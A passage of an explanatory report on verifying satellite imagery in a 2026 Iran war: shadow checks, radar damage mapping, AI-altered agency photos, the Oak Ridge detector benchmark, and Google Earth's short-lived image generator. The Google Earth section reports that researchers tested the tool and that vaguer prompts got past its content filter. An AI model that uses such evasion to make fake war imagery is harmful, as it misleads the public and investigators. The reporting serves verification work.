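φ is the latitude of the place, and δ is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. H is the time before or after solar noon, converted to an angle at 15 degrees an hour.

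If the image is captioned "Al Udeid, noon, 28 February", the latitude is 25.1 degrees north and the sun is overhead at about 8 degrees south. At solar noon H is zero, so the formula puts the sun 57 degrees above the horizon. The mast's shadow should be about 6.5 m long, but it is more than twice that in the picture, so either the caption is wrong or somebody has tampered with the image.

The investigator can also work backwards from the sun's height to the time. A sun height of 35 degrees gives H = 45 degrees, or three hours from solar noon, which at Al Udeid means about 8:45 in the morning or 2:50 in the afternoon. The shadow's direction shows which is right, since shadows there point roughly west-north-west in the morning and east-north-east in the afternoon. Misjudging the shadow's length by half a metre changes the estimated sun height by about one degree and the estimated time by about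 five minutes. A wrong guess about the mast's height, or a slope in the ground, can cause a larger error.

The date is harder to recover from shadows than the hour. The sun follows the same path on 28 February every year, so shadows can't expose a picture that is exactly a year old. The path in mid-October is also very nearly the same. The Manama original was a year and 18 days old, which is enough to change the shadows. At noon the sun over Manama is about 49 degrees high on 10 February and about 56 degrees high on 28 February, so a 10 m mast would have a shadow of 8.6 m on the earlier date and 6.8 m on the later one. An analyst who knew the height of something at the base could in principle have noticed the wrong date without finding the original.

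### What a better forger could get right

A good method should not depend on the forger being careless, as the Qatar forger was. Some steps test only whether the picture is consistent with itself and with public facts, and a capable generator, or a patient person using one, can produce a picture that passes them. Other steps compare the picture with data that the forger could change only by breaking into a company or launching a satellite.

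| Step | What a skilled forger can do | What the forger doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | Create a plausible account and caption | The satellite operator's own records |
| Geolocation | Start from a real picture of the right place | Very little |
| Shadows | Calculate the sun's position and draw shadows to match | Very little |
| Orbit check | Name a satellite that really was overhead | The operator's archive of what it photographed |
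| Embedded text and watermark | Correct the text, or use a generator that adds no mark | Very little |
| Comparison over time | Move the cars and copy the season | Pictures that others have saved, and every later picture |
| Comparison across providers | Imitate another company's style | The other company's satellites |

A shadow of the wrong length is therefore good evidence of a false caption, and a watermark is strong evidence that AI was used. A shadow of the right length or the absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that the picture is real.

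Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington who has studied fake satellite images since 2020, expects detection methods that rely on visual flaws to become less reliable as generators improve. Luke Fischer, who runs the image marketplace SkyFi, tells customers to verify the pipeline that delivered an image instead of trusting its pixels. Fischer sells access to such a pipeline, but his advice agrees with that of Zhao, who has no commercial interest in it.

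An older case shows how easily an argument about pixels can go wrong. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Four days later the Russian defence ministry presented satellite pictures that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers moving. That November, Russian state television broadcast another image, of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Strick recounts that analysts quickly identified the television image as a fabrication.

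In 2015 the investigative group Bellingcat argued that someone had altered the ministry's pictures, partly on the basis of error level analysis, which saves a JPEG image again at a known quality and measures how much each area changes. An area pasted in from another image may change by a different amount because it was compressed differently before. But a cloud, a sharp edge or a label added innocently may also change by a different amount. Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told Der Spiegel that the method was subjective and could not support Bellingcat's conclusion. Neal Krawetz, whose website Bellingcat had used for the analysis, also distanced himself from it.

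Neither criticism showed that the pictures were genuine. Bellingcat had also compared them with dated images on Google Earth, and the vegetation suggested that they were weeks older than the ministry had stated. It then bought a commercial satellite picture of one of the sites, taken on 17 July, the day of the crash, and the ministry's picture did not match it. This comparison was much better evidence, and people could assess it without taking a position on JPEG compression. There would have been less to argue about if Bellingcat had presented it first.

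### When the reference pictures disappeared

The strongest checks depend on someone else's recent satellite images. In March 2026, with the war a week old, those became hard to get.

Many newsrooms relied on Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days on 6 March. On 11 March it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of the region taken from 8 March onward, so the newest picture most customers could get was four weeks old. Planet said it would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

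Planet said the delays were meant to keep enemies from using its pictures to target American and allied forces. In March, Planet and Vantor told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders. For the April block, however, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the area, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor, which was also limiting access, said it had received no explicit request.

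American law lets the government order such a block through a licence condition called shutter control. The government has never formally done so, but it has used other methods. In October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite with high enough resolution.

Whether the block protected anyone is disputed. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem, and he suspected that the real motive was embarrassment. Iran has satellite pictures of its own, and CJR found no evidence that it had used images from any American company. But such evidence would probably be classified, so its absence from public sources is only weak evidence that Iran didn't use them.

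The harm to verification is clearer. Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the competing accounts are still unsettled. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that the delay mainly reduced how certain his team could be early on. Older images still helped with geolocation, because roads and hills don't move, but they could not show whether a building was standing that morning. Michigan Public (2026) describes Jake Godin, also of Bellingcat, trying to verify pictures of a downed aircraft in these conditions, while an internet blackout in Iran also reduced the supply of photos from the ground.

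The Washington Post got around the block by using satellite pictures that Iran had published of more than a hundred successful strikes on bases and other sites. Reporters laid each picture over the most recent Planet image available, then compared it with images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. The Copernicus images are too coarse to show much detail, but they can show whether a roof has changed colour, and Iran can't edit them. The comparisons supported the Iranian pictures. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran had not shown. In all, the Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

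Those pictures became usable evidence even though they came from a state whose media had just published a fake. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, acknowledged that recent Planet images would have allowed full confidence. A coarse image can confirm that something happened to a building, but it can't rule out that a forger exaggerated the damage.

### Finding damage by radar

Bellingcat responded to the block by mapping probable damage using European radar data. *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains how the map works. The radar satellite Sentinel-1 passes over the region regularly, and the European Space Agency publishes the satellite's data free of charge, with no American company or licence involved.

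Ollie Ballinger of University College London developed the method, which is called the Pixel-Wise T-Test. For each small square of ground, it calculates a normal range that contains 99% of the radar echoes from the year before the war, then compares the echoes since the war began with that range. A collapsed building reflects microwaves differently from a standing one, so its echo should move outside the normal range and stay there. In Bellingcat's example, the echo from a warehouse in south-west Tehran was outside the range from 14 March onwards.

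A t-test measures the change in the average against the ordinary variation:

*t = (average after − average before) / √(variance after / number after + variance before / number before)*

Suppose a roof's echo has a variance of 1 across 30 images from before the war, and its average has since dropped by 2. With five images from after the drop, t has a magnitude of about 4. With only one, assuming the same variance, the magnitude would be about 2. Across a city of a million squares, chance alone would produce tens of thousands of results that large. The map therefore needs several satellite passes to become reliable, and Sentinel-1 supplies new data only once or twice a week.

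The method uses each square as its own reference, so it avoids a common weakness of AI damage detectors, which can fail in cities unlike those in their training data. Ballinger tested it against United Nations damage assessments covering more than two million buildings in 30 cities. It scored an AUC of 0.87, which means it ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen undamaged one 87% of the time.

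That figure could make the method look better or worse than it is, because some of the labels behind it may be wrong. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024), which presents a rival method using the same satellite, objects that the test counted every building without a UN damage label as intact. Some of those buildings may have had damage that the UN analysts missed, or been damaged after the analysts finished.

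A method with a good AUC can also produce many false alarms when damage is rare. Suppose 200 of a city's 10,000 buildings are damaged, and the method flags 80% of those and 20% of the intact ones. It would flag 160 damaged buildings and 1,960 intact ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Bellingcat therefore presents the map as a way to find places worth checking and tells users to look for other images before concluding anything. It also warns that the map misses small damage, such as a hole made by a drone in the side of a tower.

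At Al Udeid, for example, the map's radar data indicated damage to a warehouse-like building. Bellingcat then checked images of the same spot from Sentinel-2, a European optical satellite that was still available, and found a large black patch on the white roof. This was real evidence of a strike on the base that *Tehran Times* had claimed to show. Because the two satellites rely on different physics, a single forged picture could not have produced both results.

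Other people can also repeat the method. A commentary from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, sets out the steps and applies them to Iran. Its author, trained only in political science, says that deciding where to look still requires knowledge of the area and that noise could be handled much better. Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) covers Iran with a different radar technique, which detects a loss of consistency between successive passes. If it agrees with Bellingcat's map, an overseer can be more confident in the statistics. But both use Sentinel-1, so comparing them can't reveal a fault in the satellite's data.

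### Impostors and trusted suppliers

Some accounts also posed as investigators who check satellite pictures, a tactic that began before the war, and presented AI-generated pictures as their findings. Hagin told AFP that open-source investigation had developed as a way around censorship in countries like Iran, and that "disinformation agents" were now preying on it.

One account used the name of MizarVision, a real Chinese company that analyses satellite images. It was created in January and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". It posted a black-and-white image of smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. The tanks matched those on Google Earth, but the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, as if somebody had copied one explosion several times. DW reports that the real company publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that every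 X account in its name was fake.

SpaceNews reports that on 28 February MizarVision posted a picture on X of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. According to Wood, it was a black-and-white WorldView-1 image from Vantor that somebody had coloured with AI. If MizarVision's statement about impostors is accurate, the account that posted it may also have been an impostor. The burning ship came from a real photo and only the colour was false, so neither "real" nor "fake" describes the picture well.

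Fakes also reached newsrooms through suppliers they had good reason to trust. An Iranian agency called SalamPix sold photographs to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them to the German picture agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, which supplied Der Spiegel and many others. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *Fact check* that the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran in early March because it suspected AI had altered some of them. Der Spiegel then found a fake in its own coverage, and so did DW, where Baig and Kietzmann work.

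German media law recognises an "agency privilege", under which a newsroom may generally rely on what a news agency delivers. The practical reason is the volume of material agencies send. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. Looking at each for one minute would take about 290 people working eight-hour days.

The photo-industry site Kaptur describes a chain of trust in which the first agency vouches for the photographer, the next agency vouches for the first, and the newspaper vouches for the last. Each company could assume that an earlier one had done the checking, so a fake might not be checked at every step. Der Spiegel could find SalamPix pictures in three separate databases, but all three had the same origin, so an overseer should count them as one source.

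Der Spiegel asked the forensics company Neuramancer to examine five suspicious pictures. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, the company classified three as probably AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. It found traces of an AI image generator in a fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, and no sign of AI generation in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guard platform without labelling them.

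The problem also predated the war. DW found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture that supposedly showed a protest in the city of Mahabad in November 2022 and had circulated for more than three years. An archive is useful for checking new pictures only if its own pictures are authentic.

### The graves at Minab

People also made the opposite mistake of rejecting true evidence. Days after the strike on the school, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic.

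Mahsa Alimardani, whose team at the human rights group WITNESS examines suspected fakes, described the accusers' reasoning in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). The accusers objected that the lighting in pictures from Minab was too good, or that a scene looked like a performance. None of them offered a forensic method. They had reason to be suspicious, because the Iranian state has a long record of lying about deaths. That record is a fair reason to check a photograph, but it isn't evidence of what the photograph shows.

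The accusation was more plausible because a fake burial picture was circulating at the same time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined that picture. A forensics expert found that it was AI-generated, and it did not match the grave pictures that Iranian state media had released. Anyone who knew it was fake could easily have assumed that the genuine picture was too. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this doubt gives people who want to deny the truth.

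Other real pictures were also called AI-generated. PolitiFact found an X account that accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated image of crowds in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken the picture. Alimardani and Rigot also describe Saeed Ismail, a real young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, a clue that also helped to expose the painted-aircraft fake. But cheap textiles often carry misspelt English as decoration.

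When most pictures are genuine, relying on weak signs of forgery means rejecting many genuine ones. As a hypothetical example, if one picture in ten is fake, lighting might look "too good" in 30% of fakes and 10% of genuine pictures. Of 1,000 pictures, 30 fakes and 90 genuine ones would then look suspicious. An overseer who rejected them all would discard three genuine pictures for every fake and still miss 70 of the 100 fakes.

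The checks that exposed the Qatar picture can also support a genuine one. If a picture of new graves in Minab is genuine, satellite images should show bare earth before the burials and rows of graves afterward, and the trees and walls around the graves should match a real cemetery there. These checks take hours or days, though someone can call a picture fake in seconds. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that the many fakes had slowed his investigators but had not changed how they work. An overseer with less time can still record a picture as unverified, but needs separate evidence to call it fake.

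## The Oak Ridge tests of software that detects fake satellite images

An investigator can take hours to compare a suspicious satellite image with archived ones. A detector gives a result almost at once, so anyone who has to screen thousands of images for a decision aid will want one. Published accuracies often exceed 95%, but developers usually measure them on fakes from the same generators that produced the training examples, and a forger can use a different generator.

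In November 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, released a harder test. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors and tested them on images from generators and real sources that they had left out of training. The best detectors were right 99% of the time on familiar material, but no detector did better than 82% when both the generators and the real sources were new. If fakes are rare, most of the images that a detector with 82% accuracy flags will be genuine.

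### What a detector looks for

Many early fake satellite images came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to make pictures and the other to distinguish them from real ones. GANs build pictures with small filters, often three or five pixels wide, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. They also tend to reproduce fine detail badly.

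*Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector designed around these flaws. The detector measures frequency, which in image analysis means how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. Calm water is mostly low frequency, while roof edges and treetops have a lot of high-frequency detail. Human eyes are poor at judging the highest frequencies, so a picture can look right even though its finest detail is statistically wrong. The detector cuts an image of one square kilometre into 256 blocks and runs small filters over each block to separate the frequencies. It keeps the filters that best distinguished real from fake in training, then combines the blocks' scores into one verdict.

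Other detectors examine texture and noise. A camera adds its own grain to every picture, and a generated image may have the wrong grain or none.

Newer detectors often use a large general-purpose vision model that is already trained. The model turns a picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and the developer trains only a small classifier on those numbers. Three of the detectors in the Oak Ridge test use CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures with captions. UnivFD relies on CLIP alone, while AIDE and Co-Spy also measure low-level traces such as frequency. The other two, SimLBR and a simple detector that Arndt and colleagues built themselves, use DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion web pictures. *SFNet* (2025) combines spatial and frequency features in a detector designed for overhead images.

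All of these give one verdict for the whole image. That suits an image generated from scratch, but a forger adding an aircraft to a runway may need to change only a few dozen pixels. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* argues that an analyst often needs to know where the change is more than whether the image counts as fake overall. Localisation software tries to mark the altered pixels. To train it, developers need a mask (a map of the altered pixels) for every example.

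Forgers alter part of a picture in three main ways. In copy-move, they copy something in the picture and paste it elsewhere in the same picture. In splicing, they paste in something from a different picture. In inpainting, they use a generator to fill a chosen area with new content.

### From Tacoma to a million images

Research on detecting AI-generated satellite images largely began with a 2021 study by Bo Zhao and colleagues. According to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), they used AI to learn what Seattle and Beijing look like from above, then applied those patterns to a street map of Tacoma. The resulting images had Tacoma's roads, but with Seattle's low buildings and greenery or Beijing's taller buildings and their shadows. A casual viewer might have blamed their odd colours on poor image quality.

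Zhao's team also tried to detect the fakes with 26 hand-designed measurements of colour, texture and frequency. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this method reached an F1 score of about 87%. F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the fakes and raises few false alarms. Geo-DefakeHop scored 100% on the same dataset of 4,032 real images and 4,032 fakes. But all the fakes came from one GAN and covered only three cities, which Chen and colleagues listed as a weakness of the dataset.

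The datasets then grew quickly. In 2022 the company DeepMedia released DM-AER, with about a million fakes from a single GAN. Meanwhile, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, were replacing GANs. *RSFAKE-1M* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines 500,000 fakes from ten diffusion models with 500,000 real images.

Geo-DefakeHop classified 52.8% of the images in this new dataset correctly; random guessing would give 50%. On DM-AER its accuracy was only 10.7%. About 10.7% of the images in DM-AER are real, so a detector that called every image real would get the same score. Geo-DefakeHop had almost certainly stopped telling real images from fake ones and was accepting nearly all the fakes as real.

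Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, tested whether a different type of network would detect fakes better. A convolutional network classifies an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the image directly. The transformer scored 95.11% and the convolutional network 87.02%. The convolutional network sometimes misclassified real images of deserts and cloudy sea as fake, probably because they have so little detail.

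Yerzhanuly drew both the training and test images from DM-AER and Zhao's dataset, so the scores show which network is better at learning those GANs but can't show that transformers generalise. UnivFD also uses a vision transformer, and it came last in the Oak Ridge test on familiar data, with 65%.

### Why a million fakes taught the wrong cues

A detector can get a perfect training score by learning one generator's fingerprints and labelling everything else real. A new generator leaves different fingerprints, so the detector labels its fakes real too. *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) calls "real" a sink class in such a detector because anything unfamiliar ends up there. The paper cites results on Chameleon, a set of fakes chosen because people had mistaken them for photographs, where a version of the detector AIDE recognised 94% of the real pictures but caught only 20% of the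 fakes.

Adding more fakes to a dataset doesn't help much if they all have the same obvious flaws. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, by the Oak Ridge team (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026), shows examples from the large datasets with blur, warped shapes and even website logos. A detector can use these flaws to separate the fakes from the real images without learning anything that would expose a careful forgery.

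A detector can also learn wrong cues from the real images. All the real images in RSFAKE-1M come from one collection, Functional Map of the World, and all those in DM-AER come from another. If every real training image has been through the same processing, a detector may learn to recognise the processing.

The team's first remedy was a prototype set of 60 images, half of them fake, released in August 2026. They placed objects by hand in sensible locations and matched sizes in metres, so that a pasted car would not be as long as a house. They recommended the set for testing detectors, since 30 fakes are far too few to train one.

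The team took the same care with the thousands of images in the November dataset. Detectors trained on RSFAKE-1M averaged 63% accuracy on the other datasets, with real and fake images weighted equally. Detectors trained on the November dataset averaged 71%, although it has only about 2% as many images as RSFAKE-1M. Some of that gain may come from overlap, because the new training set includes real images from the collections used for RSFAKE-1M and DM-AER.

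Training on more images still helps. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on between 10% and 100% of RSFAKE-1M and found that larger samples gave better results, including on DM-AER. Every sample had equal shares of images from the same ten generators, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding more images of the same kinds. The Oak Ridge comparison suggests that adding new kinds of images is a more efficient way to improve detectors.

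### The Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset

The Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD) contains 18,410 images. Of these, 8,500 are real, 7,500 are entirely generated, and 2,410 are manipulated images for testing localisation. The real images come from six public collections of satellite and aerial images, which differ in sharpness, file format and region.

Eight generators made the 7,500 complete fakes. One is a GAN and the rest are diffusion-type models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of Flux 2 are general-purpose, while the others specialise in overhead images. Two of the specialised models start from an existing scene. NeDS simulates disaster damage, and RSPaint inserts new content into a chosen area. For generators that work from text, the team used a language model's descriptions of real satellite images as prompts.

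Arndt and colleagues trained the detectors on three of the real collections and five of the generators, then ran three tests. The first used new images from the same collections and generators. The second kept the real collections but switched to the other three generators: RSPaint, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GeoSynth. The third used those three generators and real images from the other three collections.

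| Detector | Familiar data | New generators | New generators and new real sources | Real images right in the last test | Fakes caught in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with a simple classifier | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 93% | 72% |
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 82% | 79% |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 79% | 78% |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 68% | 72% |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 54% | 83% |

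The top two detectors scored 0.82 and 0.81 in the last test, a gap too small to rank them on 2,000 images. Of the two, AIDE catches more fakes, while the DINOv3 detector raises far fewer false alarms.

The two harder tests use the same 1,000 fakes, so any difference between a detector's two scores comes from the real images. Co-Spy drops from 0.86 to 0.69 because it labels more real images as fake. It wrongly flagged 272 of 333 images from one collection, OrbitalNet. A new camera can't be the reason, because OrbitalNet uses the same four satellites as two of the training collections. The hardest real images for the detectors included cloudy scenes, low-contrast scenes and land without buildings or trees, and someone monitoring a desert border would see many images like these.

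Increasing the contrast helped some detectors. SimLBR's false alarms on OrbitalNet fell from 87 to 63, but the DINOv3 detector's rose from 40 to 44.

SimLBR's false alarms are interesting because Dhakal and colleagues designed it to avoid the sink-class problem. Their idea was to learn what real images look like and treat everything else as fake. In training, they blend the list of numbers for a real image with the list for a fake one:

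*blend = α × real + (1 − α) × fake*

The real image's share of each blend, α, is picked at random between 0.5 and 0.8, and the blend is labeled as fake. The detector learns to reject images that are up to 80% real, so it draws a tight boundary around the genuine ones. This raised accuracy on Chameleon to 86%, compared with 63% for AIDE.

The method assumes that real images stay much the same, a limit that Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the same researchers then worked on GDD, where the assumption failed. SimLBR recognised 92% of real images from familiar collections but only 79% from new ones. The team expected a version of DINOv3 trained on 493 million satellite images to suit the task better, but with it SimLBR recognised only 45% of real images from new collections.

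The average for fakes also hides a large difference between generators. The DINOv3 detector caught 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 291 of 334 from GeoSynth, but only 101 of 333 from RSPaint. All five detectors did worst on RSPaint, where the most successful, Co-Spy, caught only 192. Tan and colleagues had already found some evidence of this. When they trained a detector on any one of their other nine generators, it scored between 50% and 82% on a test of RSPaint's images.

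Among the familiar generators, NeDS produced most of the fakes that were hardest to detect. Both NeDS and RSPaint start from a real scene, as the forger of the Qatar radar picture did, and NeDS is designed to add damage to real places. Detectors can learn to catch such fakes if they have examples to train on. After training on NeDS, AIDE caught 148 of 150. Fakes made with editing tools that nobody has yet included in the training remain a problem.

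### Finding the altered patch

For localisation, Arndt and colleagues tested two programs, TruFor and MMFusion, which look for areas where the noise or content doesn't fit the rest of the picture. They scored the programs with F1 again, this time counting pixels:

*F1 = 2 × correctly marked pixels / (marked pixels + altered pixels)*

If a forger alters 1,000 pixels and the software marks 1,000, of which 266 are correct, F1 is 0.266.

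The team first trained TruFor on FLDCF, a 2024 dataset of satellite images with altered patches. The trained model scored 0.951 on FLDCF's test images and 0.266 on GDD's. TruFor had scored 0.620 on GDD without any training on satellite fakes, so training on FLDCF made it much worse at finding GDD's edits.

The edits in FLDCF explain some of this. Its creators chose areas at random and had the software try to restore what was already there, whereas a forger picks a particular place and adds or removes something that matters. TruFor could therefore learn to detect FLDCF's edits almost perfectly and still be poor at detecting an aircraft added to a runway.

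Training TruFor on GDD raised its score on GDD to 0.795 but lowered its score on FLDCF from 0.486 to 0.411. Better training data therefore did not produce a general-purpose tool.

The remaining errors depend heavily on the type of edit, and less on its size. After training on GDD, TruFor scored 0.890 on inpainted patches blended into real pictures but only 0.641 on objects copied within a picture. A copied object has the same grain and lighting as its surroundings, which probably gives the software little to detect.

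Even a rough mask can save an analyst time. If the software marks one corner of an airfield, the analyst can compare that corner with last week's image before examining the rest. A blank mask is much weaker evidence, especially if the suspected edit duplicates something already in the picture.

### What a flag is worth

Half the images in the hardest test were fake, a much higher share than in most real archives. Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues (2024) reported in *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had acknowledged malicious AI manipulation of satellite images but did not consider it widespread. They expected it to become widespread.

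Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming images are fake, a base rate of 1%. The DINOv3 detector, at 93% of real and 72% of fake images right, would produce these results:

- It catches 72 fakes and misses 28.
- It flags 7% of the 9,900 real images, which is 693.
- It flags 765 images in all, and 72 / 765 is about 9%.

So ten out of eleven flagged images are real. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the detector would have to flag only about 0.7% of real images while still catching 72% of fakes.

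Likelihood ratios make it easy to recalculate for other base rates. The software is about 10 times as likely to flag a fake image as a real one (0.72 / 0.07), and about 0.3 times as likely to leave a fake unflagged as a real one (0.28 / 0.93).

| Chance of a fake before the check | Chance if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 91% | 23% |

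The top row fits routine images from a trusted supplier, where a flag justifies only a second look. The bottom row might fit an anonymous picture that helps one side in a war. In that case, a flag is strong evidence that the picture is fake, but a picture that passes still has almost a one in four chance of being fake.

The 0.3% in the top row looks reassuring mainly because fakes were rare to begin with. If the forger used something like RSPaint, the detector would catch only 30% of the fakes, and a clean result would be almost useless, lowering a 50% suspicion of forgery only to 43%.

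### A first filter

The best argument for using a detector anyway is that it saves time. If a careful check takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 images would take about 1,667 hours. Checking only the 765 flagged images would take about 128 hours and give a person the chance to confirm 72 of the 100 fakes, compared with about eight in a random sample of the same size. Only about 9% of the flagged images are fake, so a flag is poor grounds for calling an image fake but a very good way to choose which images to check.

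That argument works only if people stay just as careful as before with the images the detector doesn't flag. Automation bias could lead an analyst to treat an odd-looking picture as already checked, when without a detector they might have looked twice. Analysts would then be less likely to catch the 28 missed fakes than if they had no detector.

The 72% is also an average over three generators in equal shares, but a forger can choose which generator to use. If the detector is public, the forger can try several and publish only an image that passes. If all 100 fakes came from RSPaint, the detector would catch about 30, and only 4% of its flags would be right. Dhakal and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's worst result among the generators tested as well as its average. Even the worst result may be too optimistic, because the next generator's images could be even harder to detect.

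Ordinary handling can also remove the traces. Chen and colleagues' detector kept an F1 of over 95% on shrunken, compressed or noisy images, but they had trained it on images damaged in the same ways. Tan and colleagues tested damaged images without training on them. Compression made almost no difference, but blurring or shrinking cut accuracy from over 99% to roughly 50–75%. A picture that has passed through several social media accounts may have lost a lot of detail.

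All five detectors did worst on RSPaint, so a fake that gets past one is more likely than the average fake to get past another. Two clean results are therefore not independent, and an overseer shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios, because that would overstate how much the second detector adds.

The Oak Ridge scores may understate how well detectors could perform in use, because an agency could keep retraining them on images from new generators. Better detectors are also arriving. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, 2026) describes a single model that judges whether pictures are fake and locates edits, and reports that it works well on images from newer generators such as GPT-Image-2. The Oak Ridge tests did not include this model.

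Other features of the tests may make the scores too high. The whole-image tests cover only pictures made entirely by a generator, so the 0.82 does not measure how well a detector notices one pasted aircraft. None of the eight generators is Google's, although Google's watermark tool linked the Qatar picture to Google AI. Arndt and colleagues also note that RSPaint made all the inpainted patches and that the localisation part has no tests with new sources or new kinds of manipulation. The localisation score of 0.795 therefore comes from familiar data, and scores of that kind fell sharply when detectors were tested on unfamiliar data.

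An overseer can reasonably let the detector set the order in which people check routine images. But if a recommendation to strike depends on a single picture, people need to compare it with archived and independent images, whether or not the detector flags it.

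## Google Earth's image generator and the marks that show where a picture came from

Comparing a suspect picture with an archived one works only if the archive is reliable. Many investigators check Google Earth first, Google's free map built from satellite and aerial images. On 30 July 2026, Google added a button to it that generated an altered picture of whatever place the user was viewing. Google removed the button the next day.

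Google's main answer to its critics was that every generated picture carried a watermark. Watermarks and signed provenance records both attach information about an image's origin to the image, so a checker doesn't have to judge it by eye. They can be very strong evidence, but they prove less than people tend to assume.

### One day in July

The tool ran on Nano Banana 2, Google's image-generating model. Google's launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), told users to zoom in on a place, press "create image" and type whatever they wanted to see. Its examples included Pompeii before the eruption and a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. According to Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, the model started from real imagery of the place and returned a picture with the same light, angle and colours. Anyone in the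 world could use the tool for free, without a waiting list.

Researchers and journalists immediately tested whether the tool would fake images of damage and sensitive sites. Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and said the tool refused nothing, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's own reporters generated an image of Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal, on fire. AFP generated a bomb crater in Russia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists shows a real Russian missile silo beside a fake one made with the tool and invites readers to guess which is real.

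Google replied that it blocked harmful topics, that every image carried its SynthID watermark, and that generated images never appeared in the main map for other people to see.

The block was the weakest part of this defence. According to Deepfake Watch, BBC Verify found that slightly vaguer requests got past it. A better filter would help with pictures of craters, but whether a picture does harm often depends on its caption. *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, Google's instructions for the tool, includes a sample request to turn an empty lot into a park with a playground. After Minab, even that request could have a military use. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from wars, reported that people were already using the tool to relabel buildings as schools.

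On 31 July Google said it had seen screenshots that appeared to break its rules and was withdrawing the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards. Google plans to bring the feature back, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026). Google's release notes up to 30 November don't list its return (Google, 2026), but this is only weak evidence that the feature is still off, because they never listed its launch.

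OSINTtechnical, a large open-source intelligence account on X, seems to have overstated the harm when it called the damage to the credibility of satellite imagery "immediate, catastrophic" (Axios, *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). The feature lasted a day and made pictures people could already make. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* concedes that anyone could take a screenshot of the map and alter it with another program, which is roughly what the forger of the Qatar radar picture did. Jake Godin of Bellingcat expects a one-click version to multiply such fakes, and he is probably right. A more interesting complaint was about where Google had put the button.

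### When the reference tool makes the fakes

Investigators rely on Google Earth's dated images as a reference, so people tend to trust whatever appears to come from it. Van Ess told BBC Verify that a fake made inside Google Earth doesn't have to be convincing by itself, because "it inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

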